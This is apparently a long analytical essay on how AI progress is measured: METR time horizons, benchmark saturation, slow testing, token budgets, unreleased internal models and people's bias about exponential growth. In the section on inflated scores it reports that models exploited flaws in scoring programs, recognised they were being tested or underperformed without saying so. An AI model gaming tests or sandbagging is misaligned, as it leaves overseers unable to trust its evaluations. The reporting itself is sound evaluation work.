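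Impossible tasks could also shorten the internal horizons, which is one of three objections Naam discusses in an addendum. METR designs its tasks so that a skilled person can complete them. In real work, a researcher may ask for something that can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or an idea doesn't work. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Its odds of success on possible tasks must be 16 to one instead of four to one. If those odds are inversely proportional to task length, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as it would be if every task were possible. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length.

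Human intervention may have a similar effect. METR doesn't interrupt its agents, but a researcher may interrupt one because the plan has changed or because a quick correction is faster than waiting. The agent's work then doesn't count as unassisted, even if the agent would have succeeded alone.

Another objection is that the ECI might be the wrong index for the comparison. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on it, and their horizons in METR's January update differ about 60-fold, so four points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon. An error of a few points would change Naam's ratios by a factor of two. To explain a 33-fold gap, the error would have to be about 20 points, nearly the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

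Scoring rules can make a bigger difference than the index. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the model a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counts attempts with flagged behaviour as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain why the ratios for the frontier are about four times those for matching models, since the frontier estimate covers the best model from any company. But it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's records with an estimate for its own models. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index does suggest a lead over GPT-6 Astra. If the odds of success again follow task length, that lead is equivalent to a horizon about 2.6 times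 as long. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. Such data would allow a direct comparison.

Human familiarity and impossible tasks could together account for a factor of 20 or more, so definitions alone might explain most of the 33-fold gap. But definitions can't explain all the weaknesses in the records. Epoch AI's staff found nothing that met their standard, even though their test needed no estimates of human time. OpenAI's agents failed at three quarters of inference coding tasks but succeeded at most monitoring tasks, with the same classifier used for both figures. Researchers' complaints about judgement also match the models' poor results on METR's tasks without a clear right answer.

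Naam is therefore right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can take over 27 hours of an employee's work. His claim that the gap is growing has weaker support. OpenAI's 50% horizon has grown almost as fast as METR's, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen at least as fast as METR's trend suggests. Reliability on short tasks may be improving more slowly, but changes in what researchers delegate could produce the same pattern.

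### Why observers see different amounts of progress

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, an unevenness researchers call a "jagged" frontier. OpenAI recorded success rates of 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference coding tasks. If the two kinds of task are about equally long, those rates correspond to an elevenfold difference in time horizon, or about a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. An engineer who monitors training runs and one who writes inference code could therefore use the same model and disagree by a year about how far AI has come.

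People can also see different amounts of change when a model improves equally at everything. Suppose that the time horizon quadruples, which takes about seven months at METR's latest rate. The odds of success then quadruple on every task, with these results for three users:

| | Success before | Success after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with very hard tasks | 3% | 11% | 8 points |
| User with moderately hard tasks | 33% | 67% | 34 points |
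| User with easy tasks | 94% | 98% | 4 points |

For the user in the middle row, the tool went from usually failing to usually working. It still fails almost nine times in ten for the user with very hard tasks, and the user with easy tasks was already satisfied. Each is right about their own work, but none of them can infer the overall rate of progress from it.

Real improvements are also uneven, which widens the differences. Developers may train a new model heavily on one kind of task, so one group of users gets several doublings while another gets almost none. The average over all tasks can then rise steadily even if few people experience steady progress.

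## Why a new model's level is hard to establish within weeks

Users disagree about a new model partly because they give it different work. A standard test removes that source of disagreement, but it takes time to run. To estimate a time horizon, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses the software that lets it act as an agent. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, more than a thousand runs in all. In theory these take about a day, but the testing software often breaks or a task needs fixing. People then review runs that look like cheating, correct the scores and check that the model had a large enough token budget. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

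The wait for a published estimate has varied a lot:

| Model | Release or announcement | Wait for METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 1 day |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 25 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 31 days |

METR had an estimate ready the day OpenAI released GPT-5 because the company had given it access four weeks earlier. In May 2026, METR still had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

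These delays matter less than measurement errors, which are often much larger than the growth in horizons over the same period. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks and 21% in a month.

### Tests that models outgrow

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics, was once the standard test of language models. In Lee's account, GPT-3 had the top score, 43.9%, when the test appeared in 2020, while random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and scores then rose only slightly, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

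*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that early benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, guided research for years, whereas benchmarks now stay useful for months. It recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a benchmark at release, and considers the benchmark useless if they already score 80%.

METR's success curve shows why the starting score matters so much. If all the tasks in a benchmark take people equally long and the curve has its typical steepness, going from 80% to 90% takes 1.2 doublings of the time horizon, or about four months at METR's latest rate. Going from 10% to 90% then takes 6.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the latest rate and 44 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

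Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, suggests making questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times as good. Such a test would last longer, but at first every model would score zero, so it couldn't be used to compare them. Changing the format of the questions probably won't help much. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that format had no strong effect on saturation, and that a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors.

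METR's own tasks have had the same problem. In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of its tasks that take people eight hours or more, but its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Going from eight to 20 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the latest rate of progress.

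Longer tasks would solve this, but METR has to pay people to do them. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks add up to 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars, implying a rate of more than $300 an hour. At $50 an hour, which Lee says is the least METR pays, the work would cost $160,000. Neither figure includes the cost of designing the tasks or replacing failed attempts.

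More money can't eliminate the time that testing takes, though. A 160-hour task takes one person four working weeks, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would put their jobs on hold to do it. The UK's Zero Energy range took five months to build, long enough for time horizons to grow 2.6-fold at METR's latest rate. A test can therefore be nearly saturated by the time it is ready.

One alternative is a randomised trial, in which developers do some of their work with AI and some without it. METR's Progress Report describes METR's own version of this method as now unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work. Others run several agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task is no longer clearly defined.

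### How noise hides a change of pace

To see how long it takes to detect faster growth, suppose that one frontier model comes out each month, starting in month zero, and that true time horizons double every 3.6 months. Suppose also that each measured horizon has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. An analyst who knows that the old doubling time was exactly seven months fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measured horizons to check whether the slope is steeper than before.

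The true slope exceeds the old one by 0.135 doublings a month. The fitted slope has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of

SE = 0.5 / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the month of each release and t̄ is the average of those months. The sum grows quickly, because each extra month adds a release and also spreads the releases further apart. The results are:

| Months since the first release | Standard error, in doublings a month | Difference between the trends, in standard errors | Doubling time that would differ by two standard errors |
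|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.224 | 0.6 | 1.7 months |
| 6 | 0.094 | 1.4 | 3.0 months |
| 12 | 0.037 | 3.6 | 4.6 months |

Researchers commonly look for a difference of at least two standard errors, which takes about eight months to appear in this example. After three months, there is still a 27% chance that the fitted line will be flatter than the old trend, even though horizons are growing almost twice as fast as before. The wait would be 13 months if the error were a whole doubling, and five months if it were a quarter of a doubling. The example's error of half a doubling may be too low for the newest models, since the interval for Opus 4.6 implies an error of nearly a whole doubling.

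Real releases are irregular, which usually makes the difference harder to detect. With a release every two months, the difference after a year would be 2.9 standard errors instead of 3.6. With only three releases, at the start, middle and end of the year, it would be 2.3. A cluster of releases in the same few weeks provides a lot of information about the level at that time but very little about the slope.

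An error that affects every horizon equally leaves the slope unchanged, as ErnestScribbler found, but an uneven error can change it. Suppose the testers switch to new tasks after month six, and the new tasks make every later horizon half a doubling too long. After a year, a true doubling time of seven months would appear to be five. Testing more new releases would not reveal the mistake unless the testers also ran some older models on the new tasks.

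METR made a mistake of this uneven kind in early 2026 by misapplying regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random variation too closely. METR (2026) explained in March that the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress at the latest rate. The correction probably also accounts for most of the difference between the 14.5 hours that Becker quoted for Opus 4.6 and the 12 hours that METR gave afterwards.

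### Scores that rise after release

Even an exact score would describe a model's performance only under particular test conditions. The work of finding the instructions, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance, called elicitation, continues long after release. METR's switch to new testing software, for instance, raised its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months after the model came out. That change was within the margins of error, but other researchers have measured larger effects.

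McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models far more tokens than usual and had them summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space. The models could also submit an answer, think again and submit another. The gains from the larger token budgets, averaged over the six models, were:

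| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

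The last three rows show that extra tokens don't always help. The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, so each problem is worth about eight points. Still, a 12-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam would equal about five months of progress at the recent pace, and here it came from giving the same models more tokens. The best score on that test rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, according to Lee. The comparison is rough because McFadyen and colleagues used a subset of the questions that excluded multiple choice.

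Second attempts raised scores on every benchmark, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it was not. A person with a hard factual question usually has nobody to confirm the answer, so the 9-point gain is more realistic for ordinary use. Even that may be too high, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. But an attacker can often tell whether a break-in worked, and a mathematician can have software check a proof, so the results with feedback are more realistic for them.

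Budgets also distort comparisons between old and new models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models mostly kept improving. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. A test with a small fixed budget therefore tends to underestimate the newest models most and make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against budget instead of a single score, and comparing model generations at equal budgets over a wide range.

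A score from a model's first week is a lower bound on what the model can do. Later scores rise when somebody finds a better setup or spends more, and nobody knows in advance how far they will rise. Scores from low-budget runs are still informative because they indicate what people with little money could do with the model.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

A model that is new to the public may already be familiar to the company that made it. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. Redwood Research thought competition had since pushed companies to release models soon after training and testing them.

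METR's investigation makes it possible to measure the gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the two on each day from late February to late September 2026 and finds the internal model ahead by about five AECI points on average. The average is 4.5 or 5.4 under alternative treatments of a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. Five points is about two months of progress at dprkay's trend of 29 points a year, and would have been about four months at the pre-October 2025 rate of about 15 points a year.

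Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. Before releasing a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and train the model for uses that don't help the company's own research, such as making slides. As AI speeds up research, the company gives up more progress for each week spent on this work, so it may delay releases longer. Even if the delay stays the same, faster progress makes the difference in capability larger. A seven-month delay is a twofold difference in time horizon if horizons double every seven months, and nearly fourfold if they double every 3.6. The prediction of longer delays is a guess about incentives, and competition for customers could shorten them again, as it did before.

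Staff with early access seem to notice a difference. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Sottiaux as saying that the jump in productivity let the team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a product, and a six-month change in a schedule doesn't measure capability. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the claim while the model was private.

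Some outside testers do get access before release, usually for a short time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked, includes these cases:

| Model | Tester | Access or testing period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days |
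| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of these periods are well short of the 20 working days that European guidance suggests for most evaluations. The list covers only cases with a published duration, so it may not be typical of the industry. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

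Early results can also come from a slightly different model than the one released to the public. dprkay notes that two of Anthropic's internal models share dates with public ones, and appears to be right that they are different versions of the same models. The scores of the internal and public versions differ by 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, or about three weeks of progress.

Testers have little power to demand more time or access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes an expert who says testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Companies may also restrict what testers publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report. In September OpenAI announced that outside groups would be able to test models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*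 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. If OpenAI follows through, testers could have results ready on release day, as METR did for GPT-5.

### High scores that overstate ability

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, so the model may have partly memorized the answers. This makes new models look stronger than they are, whereas the errors described so far have mostly made them look weaker or made their scores less precise.

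Open-weight models, which anyone can download, hint at how large the effect could be. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the public ECI. On tests with private questions, they perform about as well as closed models did eight to ten months earlier. The two comparisons use different tests and may cover different periods, and training aimed at the style of popular benchmarks could produce the same pattern without any leaked questions. Whatever the cause, early public scores could make a new open model look several months more advanced than it is.

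Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent such targeted training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks, mainly in cybersecurity and machine learning, in the range that mattered most for the leading models. Companies can buy training problems in both fields, and one or two extra successes would lengthen the estimated horizon considerably. These would be real gains in ability, but only in a narrow area.

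Models can also get credit without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes many cases of cheating in tests of GPT-5, which METR found by having another AI system review the model's reasoning. Suppose a model seems to succeed at half of all four-hour tasks but cheated in one of every ten successes. Its true success rate is 45%, and on a typical success curve its horizon is about 18% shorter than four hours, a difference of about a month of progress. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count suspicious runs changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

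Automatic scoring can overstate a model's ability even when the model doesn't cheat. In 2025, METR gave an agent a small set of real software tasks, and its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Manual review is slow, so the first scores usually come out without it. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as METR's *Notes* describe, or underperform without saying so.

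### What a week, a quarter and a year can show

In a week, testers can establish that a model can do a particular task, and they can usually tell whether it is better than its predecessors on tests it has not saturated. They may also detect a very large jump. If the standard error is half a doubling and the trend is well established, a model with four times the expected horizon would be four standard errors above the trend line. But a week of failed attempts is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability, because a better setup or a larger budget might reveal it.

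Three months gives testers time to try other tools and budgets, check suspicious runs by hand and run older models on any new tasks. The next one or two releases will suggest whether an apparent jump was a fluke. The growth rate is still very uncertain after three months, and in the example above only a doubling time of 1.7 months or less would stand out from the old trend. At METR's latest rate, the best time horizon grows by almost 80% in that time, so the model that testers now understand has probably lost its lead.

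In the example, outsiders can distinguish a 3.6-month doubling time from a seven-month one quite clearly after a year. Many of the year's internal models, or their successors, will probably be public by then, so outsiders can work out roughly how far ahead the companies were. They will know the average rate of progress over the year much better than the current rate, because a change in the last two or three months would have little effect on the fitted line.

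## How people judge the pace

Most people judge the pace of AI from their own use of it and from what they hear about the latest release, without waiting a year for the measurements to settle. Experiments on how people extrapolate growth, and on how well they judge AI's effect on their own work, show that such impressions can be badly wrong. Specialists' forecasts have also been wrong, sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

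### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five consecutive years, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict intuitively what it would be five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer was above 20,000. Someone who assumed it would keep rising by 93 a year, as it had in the last year, would have answered 613. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of the experiment 90% of people gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. People did no better when they saw the series as a graph.

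Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria described people's answers with a simple formula:

perceived growth factor = α · (true growth factor)^β

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* describes people's estimates with two parameters: α, a constant multiplier, and β, the fraction of the true growth exponent that the estimates reflect. α was 1 or slightly more, and β was typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people extend a series that grows 2.7-fold a year as if it grew 1.2-fold a year.

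In one study that Teichman and Zamir describe, about a third of participants multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods and ignored compounding. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow by about 21% a month. A person who made the same mistake would expect them to be 3.5 times as long after a year, but with compounding they would be about ten times as long.

The bias also appears outside the laboratory. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that people underestimate both the interest rate on a loan and the future value of an investment. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

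*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) compared Americans' beliefs about the spread of COVID-19 with official case counts. In March 2020, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7% on average. They missed how fast cases were growing because they overestimated the earlier counts, not because they thought the epidemic was small.

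### Which corrections work

Many obvious remedies fail to correct people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir describe experiments in which prizes of up to $75 for accuracy made no difference, and others in which people still underestimated growth when they had calculators and spreadsheets. Economics and business students who had taken relevant courses did better than other students but still showed the bias. Immediate feedback improves the next estimate, but people rarely get it outside a laboratory. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that people strongly overestimate how accurate their answers are, so they may not look for help either.

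Two corrections improved people's estimates in the COVID-19 studies. Lammers and colleagues told some participants, in three sentences, that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. This made their guesses about the past week more accurate. In another study, everyone knew the doubling time and predicted cases 15 days ahead. Some first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who made only the final estimate. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German study, reports that a short educational intervention reduced the bias.

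The wording of the question matters even more. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) described the same imaginary epidemic in four ways to 459 students at Swiss universities. The epidemic began with 974 cases and reached about a million after 30 days.

| Growth described as | Question | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
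|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days? | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days? | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Time until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Time until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 21% |

When the epidemic doubled only every eight days, the median answer to the last version was again correct, at 80 days. This suggests that the correct medians in the last two rows were not just luck, even though a month is a natural guess. People who knew about the bias still showed it.

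If the same holds for AI, "doubling every 3.6 months" is a better description than "21% a month", and people will predict when AI will reach a given level more accurately than what level it will reach by a given date. For example, at METR's latest rate, a 27-hour time horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, in about nine and a half months.

### Whether the bias extends to AI

None of these experiments tested judgments about AI, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. However, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, describes many people in technology comparing AI with the pandemic, and quotes one entrepreneur's summary, "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything."

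The parallel is limited because the Swiss students could assume the epidemic would keep growing at the stated rate, while nobody knows whether AI progress will. Someone who predicts slower progress may have a good reason, such as a shortage of computing power. The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann made a similar objection to the 1975 experiment, pointing out that pollution need not grow exponentially and that the participants could reasonably have assumed it would not. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but note that many later studies found the same bias.

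The bias should also depend on the measure. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended linear trends precisely and largely without bias. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly in a straight line for years at a time, so people who follow it should be less prone to the bias than people who follow time horizons in hours, which grow exponentially.

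Researchers could test the inference by showing people METR's data twice, once with the real labels and once as an unnamed quantity, and asking them to extend it each time. A difference between the answers would show how much people's opinions about AI add to or offset the general bias.

### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

People can also misjudge AI's effect on work they have just done. The best evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude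 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but developers believed it had taken about 48. They could not easily notice the mistake, because each developer did a given task only once, either with AI or without it.

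The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It is more certain that the developers misjudged it, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that the result might not apply to other settings, since these developers knew their projects very well and the projects had unusually high standards. Other experiments, mostly on artificial tasks, had found that AI made programmers faster.

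### Later evidence on speed

The trial describes tools that are now far out of date. METR began a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
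| Original developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither result from the second trial rules out zero effect, but METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than both. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

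The effect of withholding tasks can be large. Suppose that developers leave a third of their work out of the trial because AI would cut the time it takes by 60%, and that AI saves 4% of the time on the rest. The trial would measure a 4% saving, but the saving across all their work would be about 23%. METR calls its data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up grew, and is redesigning the study.

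Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the one the first trial exposed. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The answers can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project.

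The respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the developers in the first trial believed at the time, which was that AI let them finish in 20% less time, or work 1.25 times as fast. The trial found that they worked 0.84 times as fast with AI as without it. The two groups did different work, and value is not the same as speed, but people do not seem to have corrected the earlier overestimate in hindsight. If they still overestimated by the same factor of about 1.5, a reported doubling would be a true gain of about a third.

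METR found other signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents gave a multiplier of ten or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Most people METR emailed did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

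Logs of people's work with AI give another estimate, though it is no more conclusive. In a small exploratory analysis by METR (2026), seven of its technical staff appeared to save time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code in January. METR treats this range as a soft upper limit on the benefit because it covers only tasks people chose to do with AI. The combined evidence suggests that AI went from slowing some experts down to speeding them up within about a year, but it does not establish by how much.

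### GPT-5 and talk of a plateau

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were disappointed, and commentators suggested that AI progress had plateaued. The name had led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, so users had already seen most of the improvement.

The size of the advance depends on which earlier model one compares GPT-5 with:

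| Compared with | Time before GPT-5 | Gain in time horizon | Gain on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Under 4 months | 1.5-fold | About 3 points |
| GPT-4 | 29 months | More than 50-fold | About 24 points |

GPT-5's 1.5-fold gain over o3 fits a doubling time of about seven months, given the short time between their releases. Its three-point gain on the ECI was slightly below the recent pace, but the difference was within the margins of error. GPT-5 therefore gave little reason to think that progress had stopped. It was a poor result only against expectations of much faster growth, such as a time horizon of eight hours by that summer.

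An experiment from the 1970s suggests why frequent releases might hide fast growth. Teichman and Zamir report that people who saw the series 3, 20, 148 predicted its growth better than people who saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, although both series covered the same period. Larger gaps between the numbers made the change more obvious. Someone who tries every new model is like the people who saw the longer series, while someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 saw a dramatic change. Nobody appears to have tested whether this explains the reaction to GPT-5.

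The idea of a plateau persisted after the launch. Ge and colleagues proposed their S-shaped curve in February 2026, when a newer model had already exceeded the curve's ceiling.

The reaction to Claude Opus 4.6 that same month was the opposite. Coast FM describes the mood in the technology world as going from feverish to panicked when METR published its estimate. One METR researcher told old college friends to expect more chaos than anyone alive had experienced. The measurement alone didn't justify either calm or panic. Joel Becker, who had co-led the developer trial, told Sky News that METR was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements because the range of possible values was so wide. He still thought progress was accelerating, and had stopped paying into a pension.

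### What people expect next

People can agree about what AI can do today and still disagree about how fast it is improving. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its staff and the US public, and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

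Exponential growth bias could produce this pattern, because people who extrapolate in a straight line from the same starting point will expect less progress. The survey does not show that the bias was the cause. Anthropic's staff can use models that the public has never seen, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. The answers also depend on what counts as Nobel-level.

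Outside experts gave much later dates for a broader milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction), assuming AI reaches this milestone this century.

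These dates are consistent with the expectations of Anthropic's staff. A person could expect a single discovery by 2030 and the panel's milestone 20 years later, because the discovery depends on what AI does best and the milestone depends on the occupation where AI does worst.

Answers about distant milestones also depend heavily on wording. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, discussed by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. Different wordings of the same milestone moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

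The direction of change is more informative than the dates. In a survey one year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates. If forecasters were using all the available evidence, they should be as likely to revise their dates later as earlier. Repeated revisions towards earlier dates suggest that they had been underestimating progress, although different groups of forecasters are not fully independent because they read the same news.

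### How forecasts have turned out

Researchers can check short-term forecasts against results. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks a year ahead. They expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored about 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 68%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in a contest for 2023, and that AI experts underestimated it by even more than the forecasters did.

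Slow early progress also misled people about ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and many people expected meaningful progress to take years. OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024.

Formal methods can do better than intuition, but they also make sizable errors. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six of them on past data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and used it to predict the second. They then fitted it to the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a benchmark score. The typical errors for leading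 models, in percentage points, were:

| | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through users' ratings of the models | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined score on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked better than training compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. With so few leading models in each group, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

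Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates and user ratings because these were available for almost every model. In early 2025 they predicted that the best agents would score 87% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. Some of them thought this was too low, since the method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. The forecast turned out to be about six points too high. The best result Anthropic had reported by then was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5. This error was smaller than the method's typical error on past data.

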